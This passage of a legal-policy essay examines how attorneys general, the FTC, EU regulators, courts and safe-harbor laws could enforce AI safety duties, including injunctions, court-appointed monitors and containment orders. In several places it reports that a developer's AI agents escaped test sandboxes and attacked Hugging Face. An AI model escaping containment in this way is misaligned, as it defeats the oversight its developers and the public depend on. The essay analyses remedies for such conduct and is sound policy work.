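Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under the California, New York and Illinois acts. The New York and Illinois acts also expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's has no equally explicit ban (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). California's Supreme Court held in 2013 that a plaintiff can use the state's Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that doesn't itself provide for private suits, unless the legislature has forbidden it. A business that lost money because a developer ignored its own safety framework might therefore try to enforce California's act, SB 53, this way, though it could not collect the penalty.

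Attorneys general can also act together. On 3 August 2026, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face attack. The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI could resume the tests once it showed that it could run them responsibly. The attorneys general wrote that, until then, the tests posed "an imminent risk of serious harm" to their citizens. They did not identify anyone in their states whom the attack had injured.

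The letter was a request, so OpenAI did not have to stop testing. To force the company to stop, an attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the tests broke a particular law. The letter said only that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy.

Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and posed "an ongoing risk of substantial harm" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). By then, OpenAI had announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Arámburo and Khanna, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to that decision,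 because the company had many other reasons to slow down after the attack.

Small states can share lawyers and costs by acting together, but this does not give them AI experts. The 15 attorneys general relied on press reports and Hugging Face's own account of the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the agents had escaped from a test. That distinction could decide a case under a law like New York's original ban, which did not cover tests.

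All 15 attorneys general were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, whereas California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, is a Democrat. Attorneys general do not always split by party over AI. Forty-two of them, from states and territories including New York, Illinois and Texas's Republican neighbours Oklahoma and Louisiana, signed a letter about AI companies' treatment of children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*). Broad coalitions may be easier to form when voters can picture the victims.

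### Florida's suit has victims

Two months before it signed the August letter, Florida sued OpenAI on a more conventional basis. The complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. The state is suing under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

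The alleged harm to users makes the case much easier to bring. Florida can point to millions of ChatGPT users in the state, including thousands in the county where it sued. An Iowa attorney general who sued over a test that caused no harm in a Californian data centre would first have to explain the test's connection to Iowa. Florida also says it is making no federal claims, which should help keep the case in state court.

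But a victory for Florida would not establish that a developer breaks the law by running a dangerous test that hurts nobody. Neither would an earlier investigation by several states, in which New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in June. The subpoena covered advertising, user retention, health data, the treatment of children and elderly people, and the company's models and internal policies (CNA's *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026)).

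### What "likely" means at the FTC

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This standard is close to the test for unreasonable risk, and the FTC can apply it before anyone is hurt.

The word "likely" may exclude improbable harms, even severe ones. In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network, though there was no evidence that anyone had misused them. The FTC reasoned that a practice could be likely to cause injury even if the probability was low, as long as the possible harm was large. A federal appeals court doubted this when it put the order on hold, because it did not think "likely" could include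 something with a low likelihood. On the court's reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe might not count, however many people it would kill.

The court threw out the FTC's order in 2018 for a different reason. The order told LabMD to adopt a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do, which the court held was too vague to enforce. An order to test AI models "safely" would have the same problem.

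The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first unfair practice. It obtains an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

The FTC's investigation of AI companies became public on 30 September 2026, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas, each 50 pages long, covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

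These inquiries began after the FTC had lost much of its independence. On 29 June the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to fire FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)). A president could now push the FTC to pursue a developer he dislikes or spare one he favours.

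Anthropic has told investors that it expects to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the FTC's actions appear to confirm this, since the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. But the evidence is thin, because an FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies, which the spokesperson didn't name, had received such demands too.

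### The AI Office and a specialist agency

The EU's AI Office has the clearest mandate. It can examine a model, including its source code, through the developer's own systems, and it can hire outside experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model, so it can learn about risks that no consumer would complain about.

But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates over trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission could easily agree to drop a large fine in trade talks if the risk had hurt no Europeans.

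An American specialist agency could inspect AI developers and act on what it found, as nuclear regulators do. A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But Congress probably could not protect the agency's head from political pressure, because *Slaughter* applies to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, not just to the FTC (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*, 2026). The decision does not restrict how states design their own agencies.

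A specialist agency may also grow too close to the industry. It would regulate only a handful of companies, hire many of its experts from them, and later lose many of those experts to the same companies, which pay more. An attorney general is less likely to have this problem because AI is a small part of the job.

It would therefore make sense to have a specialist agency inspect developers and to let attorneys general sue independently. A developer might then face conflicting demands, but a single official friendly to the developer could not stop all enforcement.

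### Could private citizens do it instead?

American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters when the government doesn't. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must usually give 60 days' notice and can't proceed if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court let environmental groups seek penalties from a company that had repeatedly put too much mercury into a South Carolina river. The trial judge had found no proof of harm to the environment. The groups had standing because some of their members had reasonably stopped swimming and fishing there.

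AI safety groups would struggle to find similar members. A hospital might disconnect its computers for fear of escaped AI agents, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court held that people can't create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a hypothetical danger. The hospital would need evidence that its own systems were at serious risk.

Fraud law can let people sue without being victims themselves. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15–30% of the proceeds. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that these plaintiffs have standing because the government has in effect assigned them part of its own claim. The dissenters in *TransUnion* cite six similar laws from the first Congress that let informers sue over harm to the public and share the penalty.

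An engineer could already sue under the False Claims Act if her employer lied about safety to win a federal contract, but the Act would not cover a reckless test unrelated to such a contract. Congress would have to write a similar law for AI, and its constitutionality would be uncertain. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that False Claims Act plaintiffs unlawfully exercise executive power, although several appeals courts had upheld their role.

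A state could avoid most of these problems in its own courts. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Private plaintiffs can sue to enforce it without having been injured, and they keep a quarter of the penalty. They have brought thousands of cases, and many businesses now post warnings whether or not there is much danger. A similar law for AI could lead developers to produce many documents about risk without making their systems safer.

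The three AI statutes exclude or omit such suits, probably for several reasons. Developers feared expensive litigation over vague duties. Private lawyers could demand internal documents that describe how to misuse a model. They might also settle cases in exchange for fees and a promise that does little for safety. Legislators may have thought one public enforcer per state was enough to watch a handful of developers.

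But if the attorney general doesn't act, nobody else can seek the penalty. The Midas Project, for example, could only publish its complaints about OpenAI and hope the attorney general would act. A citizen suit would work well for its September allegation about missing safety ratings. A legislature could let private plaintiffs sue over missing documents and clear breaches of a framework after notifying the attorney general, and leave claims of unreasonable risk to the state.

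### Will Congress displace the states?

Congress can remove all of these state powers by overriding, or "preempting", state laws, and its members have tried several times to do so for AI. One attempt failed in July 2025, when senators voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate draft with the duty of care would also override state laws, as would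 parts of the bill that Anthropic offered to Congress in October.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The president's administration can challenge a state law in court, though he can't repeal it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to bring such challenges. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the task force had not challenged the California or New York acts as of July 2026, but Illinois's might be more open to challenge because of its annual audits.

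The effect of preemption would depend on its wording. The House draft would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That phrase seems to cover SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, but it less clearly covers consumer protection and nuisance law, which apply to every business. California could argue that its case against OpenAI should continue, while OpenAI would reply that the state was using a general law to regulate model development.

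Congress could also set a single national standard and let states enforce it alongside the federal government. It did this for children's online privacy in 1998, when it allowed state attorneys general, as well as the FTC, to sue under the federal law. A similar AI law would spare developers from conflicting state rules, and states could still enforce it if a president lost interest in doing so.

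## Can a court stop a model from being trained or released?

Suppose an attorney general learns of the 40-day test at the end of its tenth day. If the whole test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion accident, spread evenly over the 40 days, stopping it that night removes three-quarters of the risk, or $75 million of expected harm. The threat of a fine is meant to deter the developer beforehand and has already failed by then, but an injunction can still prevent the accident.

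A court's power to stop a model from being trained or released matters most when nobody could repair the damage. A judge who wrongly lets a factory pollute a stream for another year can make its owner pay for the clean-up, but no payment would make up for a million deaths. If she wrongly stops a safe test, she can lift the order later, and the developer will have lost time and money.

An injunction also works only if the developer obeys it. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally violates an injunction owes at most $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Defying an order for the last 30 days of the test would therefore cost at most $180,000. Contempt of court is a stronger threat. A California judge can keep someone in jail until she does what the court ordered, and a federal judge can impose daily fines that keep rising.

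A trial may take years, so the attorney general would first ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over.

### Whales, sonar and the word "likely"

Environmental groups sued the US Navy over the risk its sonar training posed to marine mammals off southern California. Chief Justice John Roberts's Supreme Court opinion in the case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), set out what a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction in federal court: that she is likely to win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

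The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm when the rest of the case was strong. Roberts called that too lenient. He then ruled for the Navy because the need to train crews to find enemy submarines outweighed any harm to the whales, so he did not decide how much danger they were in.

Read literally, this test excludes most catastrophic risks, because a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is not likely. An attorney general could rely instead on a smaller, more likely harm. After OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control, a judge might well accept that escaped agents will probably break into somebody's computers, and that money can't undo the theft of patients' records. The attorney general could also point out that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. Roberts thought it relevant that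 the sonar use was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects." A developer testing a model with unprecedented abilities has no such record, though Roberts did not say that novelty lowers the standard.

Federal agencies get little special treatment when they ask for a preliminary injunction. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges should apply the usual test unless Congress has clearly told them not to. If Congress wants a future AI regulator to stop improbable catastrophes, it should write a different test into the law.

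### California's easier rule for the state

California's courts give public enforcers an advantage. In 1980 IT Corporation opened a hazardous waste site in Imperial County. The county said the site's permit covered only waste from the geothermal and pesticide industries, and an official found that about two-thirds of the waste received over two months came from other sources.

Chief Justice Rose Bird upheld an injunction against IT Corporation in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). She reasoned that when legislators ban an activity and specifically authorize injunctions against it, they have already decided that it harms the public. If the government will probably win at trial, the judge therefore presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would do it "grave or irreparable" harm, the judge must compare the actual harms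 on both sides. IT Corporation's lost revenue did not meet that standard, partly because the company could keep handling the waste its permit allowed.

The Unfair Competition Law authorizes injunctions, even against someone who only "proposes" to break it, so this presumption could help California in its case against OpenAI. The state has used it against large technology companies before. In 2020 an appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction requiring Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors, although the companies said they would have to rebuild their businesses. Voters changed the law on classifying drivers before the injunction took effect.

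SB 1047 would also have authorized injunctions for any violation, so the bar in a case under the bill might have been lower than the "high but reachable" bar Calvin described when he defended it. SB 53 authorizes injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but not to enforce its safety and transparency duties.

A developer with several models on sale would be in much the same position as IT Corporation if a judge held back one of them. A start-up with a single model could more easily show grave harm. Bird wrote that the judge should then aim to minimize the harm from a mistaken interim decision. Judge Richard Posner turned a similar idea into a formula in a 1986 case between two hospital suppliers. A court should grant the injunction if:

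P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

*P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. The other terms are the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order and the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

Suppose the state has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion accident before trial. The expected harm is $100 million, so the left side is 40% of that, or $40 million. An order to install $50 million of containment passes, because the right side is 60% of $50 million, or $30 million. An order to hold the model back for six months, at a cost of $5 billion, fails, because the right side is $3 billion. It would pass only if the chance of the accident were above 7.5%.

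Under Bird's presumption, the state doesn't have to prove these figures at the start, but getting an injunction can still take months. Imperial County sued in February 1981 and got its injunction in August, after nine days of hearings. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order much faster, but in California it normally lasts only a few weeks.

### How probable must the harm be?

Courts were acting to prevent harm long before these tests existed. Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, a judge can forbid an activity that would become a nuisance. In older cases, judges required near certainty that the harm would occur. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), an English paper maker sued a chemical manufacturer that was piling up waste beside the river upstream of his mill. The waste would eventually leak a poisonous liquid. The judge refused to intervene, partly because someone might find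 a way to make the liquid harmless before it leaked.

An AI developer could make the same argument, promising that its safety research will be ready before its models become dangerous. The argument is weaker if the danger could arrive without warning. The paper maker could watch the heap and come back to court if it became a threat, but people at risk from an AI model might not have time to do that.

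Later American judges have been more willing to weigh probability against severity. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical landfill above an abandoned coal mine at Wilsonville and requiring its owner to dig up the waste. The state had licensed the site, and the village mostly feared what would happen if the ground sank. Justice Howard Ryan wrote in a separate opinion that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify an injunction. That is close to an expected-harm test, though he gave no numbers.

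Some judges have gone further. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) cites a 1946 case about coal mining that threatened to make the ground sink beneath a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the mining, but the appeals court reversed him, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." No court can apply that literally, since running the railway also gambles with human life. But an attorney general could quote it against a developer who says that the odds of harm are tiny.

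In April 1974 a federal judge shut down a plant that was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. An appeals court suspended the order within days. A year later it ruled that the danger required a remedy but was too uncertain to justify closing a plant that employed about 3,000 people, so it gave the company time to switch to disposing of its waste on land. Similarly, a judge who is unsure how dangerous an AI test is might order better containment and let the work continue.

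### Engineered bacteria in a potato field

Scientists at the University of California planned to treat plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans with genetically altered bacteria in May 1984, to help the plants resist frost. It would have been the first deliberate release of such organisms into the open environment. A congressional subcommittee called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk." A federal judge stopped the experiment about a week before it was due to start.

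On appeal in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, Judge J. Skelly Wright (1985) kept the ban on the experiment in place without finding that the bacteria were dangerous. The experiment could not go ahead until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had approved it, had properly assessed its environmental effects. NIH had banned all such releases in 1976, when it warned in its impact statement that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it. Two years later, NIH gave its director power to make exceptions, but it never issued the clearer standards the director had suggested. Wright lifted the lower court's wider ban on approving other releases, which he thought went too far.

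This approach lets a judge stop a release without estimating the chance of disaster, but only until the paperwork is done. By 1986 another federal agency had permitted a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, to test altered bacteria. Judge Thomas Hogan (1986) heard a challenge to the permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, and the court upheld the permit, according to ELR's account of the case (1986). Field tests went ahead in 1987 without any known ecological damage. In hindsight, the injunction delayed a useful experiment by about three years, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1984.

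The environmental law in the sonar case applies to decisions by federal agencies, and no agency has to approve an AI model before its release. The nearest equivalent is SB 53's requirement that a large developer publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. California could argue that a release without one is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a judge to bar the developer from offering the model until it publishes the summary. Roberts's opinion in the sonar case would help the developer, because he wrote that a missing environmental study is not by itself a reason to stop the activity.

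The opponents of the bacteria also had months of notice, and the approval was public. An AI developer can announce and release a model on the same day, and may never announce an internal test.

### A black hole under Geneva

In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or one of two other exotic products. They sued on the ground that the United States had not done an environmental study. Judge Helen Gillmor (2008), in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid less than 10% of the construction cost and had no vote in CERN's decisions.

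The plaintiffs lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that speculative fear of future harm did not give the plaintiffs standing, and that destruction of the earth was "in no way attributable" to the missing study. CERN was not properly before the court, so no ruling could have stopped the collider. Opponents also sued in Switzerland, in Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights, but Physics World reported that none of the cases had led to a decision on the merits. CERN's treaties gave it immunity in Switzerland.

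*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) considers what a judge should have done if she had reached the physics. It starts with a looser test that some courts used, under which the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and the hardships must tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour. The hardships do, because the end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment. But a judge might have only ten days before the hearing to decide whether the questions are serious. She can't check the calculations herself, and nearly every qualified expert either has a career that depends on the field or fears for his life.

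Cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve the judge's problem. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Finite numbers are hardly better, because changing a few guesses can reverse the result. Posner estimated that an earlier American collider would produce a net loss of $100 million, assuming a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years. Johnson changed two of the guesses, lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raising the yearly research benefits from $250 million to $350 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

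A very small estimate of risk also depends on the argument behind it being right. Johnson draws on a formula by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer's safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and such a mistake would mean a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the true figure is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

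Johnson would therefore have judges examine the people and the reasoning behind a safety claim. He suggests asking how new and unsettled the underlying theory is, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether groupthink could have hidden them, and whether the experts had something to gain. CERN does poorly on several of these questions. Physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but others showed in 2001 that CERN's might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate. After a respected physicist questioned that theory, CERN moved to a new argument in 2008. All five members of its safety group worked in its own theory division, and one CERN theorist later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion."

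These questions help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance of safety, but a badly reviewed experiment may still be safe. They would also count against almost any frontier research if judges applied them strictly. Johnson didn't take a position on whether a court should have stopped the collider. His approach suits AI better than the collider in one respect, because a judge would have more evidence. She could ask how often the developer's agents had escaped from sandboxes it had called secure, and whether it had set the release date before its safety team finished work.

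### What could a judge order?

California has asked for an injunction and abatement in the OpenAI case, and a court has a range of orders to choose from.

| Order | Could the court check compliance? | Could it reverse the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Mostly, from records of computing use | Yes, by resuming from a saved copy |
| Withhold a release | Easily for public access, less so for internal use | Yes |
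| Add containment | Yes, with expert inspections | Yes, but not the money spent |
| Appoint an outside monitor | Yes, from the monitor's reports | Yes |
| Secure the weights | Only for the copies it knows about | Yes |
| Delete the weights | Only for the copies it knows about | No, except by training again |

A pause in training need not be drastic. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for several days in September 2026 and then resumed. Defining what has to stop is harder, because a developer could call the same work "fine-tuning" or "evaluation." A judge might do better to limit the computing power the developer can use.

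Withholding a release protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but not from the developer's own agents, which caused the trouble at Hugging Face. Withholding a release is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks already rely on. The final text of California's SB 1047 required developers shutting down their models to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

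Courts scrutinize orders that require a developer to act, such as an order to improve containment, more closely than simple prohibitions. Bird's presumption still applies to such orders, according to a case summary by the law firm Severson. An order to improve containment must also be specific, or it may fail as the FTC's order against LabMD did. "Disconnect the test machines from the internet and have someone read the alerts at all hours" would probably be specific enough.

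A monitor could handle details that the judge can't foresee. When Microsoft settled an antitrust case with the US government, a court approved a committee of three software experts who worked at the company's offices, could read its source code, and were paid by Microsoft. A monitor at an AI developer would need similar access. Unlike the evaluators that developers now invite in, the monitor would stay until the court ended the appointment.

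Deleting a model's weights is the most extreme remedy. An early draft of SB 1047 allowed it in some cases. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic objected that deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create. It proposed "full securing" instead, which meant deleting all but a minimal number of copies and keeping the rest under high security. The final bill mentioned neither remedy but let a court grant any relief it considered appropriate.

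Before trial, fully securing a model makes much more sense than deleting it. Deletion would destroy evidence and make an appeal almost pointless. The FTC has made companies delete models. For example, the photo app Everalbum had to delete facial recognition software it had trained on its users' pictures, but this was part of a settlement and was based on how the company had used the data. After trial, deletion might be justified if a model is too dangerous for anyone to use and the developer can't protect it from theft. Even then, the court could never be certain that no copy remained.

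### Once the weights are public

None of these orders works well after a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and remove the safeguards. An injunction binds the developer and people acting with it, but not an unconnected person abroad who has already saved a copy. SB 1047 reflected this limit in its definition of a "full shutdown", which covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer still controlled.

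In 1999 the film industry's licensing body sued people in a California court for posting a program that unlocked DVDs, claiming that it revealed a trade secret. A judge ordered them to take it down, but in 2004 an appeals court reversed the order because the program had already spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a court could still order it to stop hosting them and to withhold updates, which might slow their spread. But an order is more useful before publication, because published weights can't be recalled. NIH had a similar worry about bacteria in 1976, since ending an experiment wouldn't bring them back. A judge who is equally unsure about two models should therefore be quicker to delay the one whose developer plans to publish its weights.

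### Europe's power to recall

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request, without first persuading a judge, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate." The article sets no minimum probability of harm. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

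A provider that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine, but it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can suspend a measure while they consider the case. The provider has to go to court to avoid the measure, whereas a preliminary injunction against an American developer takes effect only if a court grants it.

A recall could be as simple as cutting off European customers if the model runs on the provider's own servers. It would not stop the provider from training the next model or selling this one elsewhere. Recall has little meaning for a model whose weights are public. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a provider can't do any of those things to copies on other people's computers.

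### Judges, rivals and free speech

Judges can appoint their own experts and have handled cases about bacteria and sonar without understanding those subjects, which helps answer the most common objection to AI injunctions, that judges don't understand the technology. A judge needs little knowledge of machine learning to decide whether someone should read the alerts at night, but might be guessing when deciding whether a new training method is safe. Mistakes could also be expensive. A private plaintiff usually has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong, but California's government doesn't. When the state sues, the developer would therefore bear the whole cost of a mistaken pause, which is a good reason to keep the first order short and narrow.

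Developers will also argue that a pause helps foreign competitors, whom an American court usually can't stop. Judges may take this argument seriously, especially if the armed forces use the company's models, because Roberts gave great weight to the Navy's judgment about military needs in the sonar case. The state can reply that the effect on competition depends largely on what the court orders. A company might lose its lead if it couldn't train for six months, while a requirement to build a stronger sandbox might delay it by a week. The Navy challenged only two of the six restrictions the trial judge had imposed, and it trained under the other four. A poorly contained model may also be easier for a foreign rival to steal.

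The free-speech objection is strongest against an order not to publish weights. American courts treat computer code as a form of speech, and they are very reluctant to forbid speech in advance. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld another order against posting the DVD program, reasoning that code does things as well as expressing ideas, and that the government can regulate what it does. The case for treating weights as expression is even weaker, since they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read. An order to fix a sandbox is even less like censorship, because it restricts what the company does with its machines.

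In 1979 a US judge blocked a magazine article because of a catastrophic risk. The government had sued to stop *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren thought that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that wrongly letting it publish might contribute to nuclear war, so he granted an injunction. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case.

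## Should following a safety plan protect a developer from penalties?

An injunction specifies what a developer must do, so the developer knows how to avoid a penalty. Some legislators would offer similar certainty in advance through a safe harbor, a rule that protects developers from liability or penalties if they meet stated conditions, usually publishing a safety plan and following it.

### Four strengths of protection

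Full immunity ends a case even if the company was careless. Michigan gave it to drug companies from 1996 to 2024. A patient could not win a product liability suit over a drug that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, unless the company had bribed the agency or hidden information from it.

An affirmative defence also defeats the claim, but the company has to prove that it qualifies. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued for negligence over a data breach can avoid liability by proving that its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

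Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes that the company is not liable unless the other side proves otherwise. Texas gives this presumption to manufacturers whose products met a mandatory federal safety standard. The injured person can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was too weak to protect the public from unreasonable risk, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information when the government set the standard.

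The weakest protection counts following the plan as one factor among several, as in SB 1047's test of reasonable care. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works similarly.

A presumption can protect a developer better than an affirmative defence when the developer alone has the evidence. In the 40-day test, a developer relying on a defence would have to produce staffing records to prove that someone had read the alerts at night, whereas with a presumption the state would have to find evidence that nobody had.

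Texas has come closest to offering a compliance defence against penalties imposed before harm occurs. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties without proving an injury. A company can avoid them if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through adversarial testing. The same clause also refers to substantial compliance with NIST's AI risk framework, but its awkward wording makes it unclear whether compliance is enough by itself. The law mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, so it offers little guidance on how a defence would work for unreasonable risk.

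### Illinois's liability shield

PPC Land reported that Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report summarizing its risk assessments. The developer had to follow the protocol until it released the model.

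Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, so a merely careless developer could have been liable for smaller harms but not for critical ones.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the developer's tests, its danger thresholds and the actions it "may take" if a model reached them. A developer didn't need either document for a new model if it expected no material difference in capability or risk between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer could also qualify by writing a similar protocol and then either agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The agency had to get access to the models, but the models didn't have to pass its tests.

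OpenAI testified for the bill. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic came out against the bill in mid-April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants juries to punish near misses, told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible."

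In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. This explanation is weak, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and its sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI."

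OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, which became the Illinois act with annual audits. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

### The same shield against penalties

SB 3444 concerned liability for critical harms that had already happened, so it would not have blocked a penalty for a test that hurt nobody. But a legislature could easily copy its design into a law against unreasonable risk by exempting any developer that published a protocol, followed it, and did not create the risk intentionally or recklessly.

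This would remove most of the duty to be safe. A developer that failed to watch its tests around the clock would lose its protection only if it had promised to watch them or the state could prove recklessness. In the 40-day test, the engineers' ignored warnings might prove recklessness, but a developer whose engineers had noticed nothing would keep its protection. The law would then penalize little beyond broken promises, which SB 53 already penalizes.

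For the largest accidents, shielding developers from penalties could do more damage than shielding them from liability. In the containment example, liability was too weak to make the developer with $20 billion in assets pay for containment, so removing liability changes nothing. The threat of a $400 million fine was strong enough, but if following its own plan exempts the developer from the fine, it will skip containment again.

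Liability works well for accidents that a developer can pay for, so SB 3444's shield would have been most harmful just above its $1 billion threshold, where developers could most likely still pay.

### Honest mistakes

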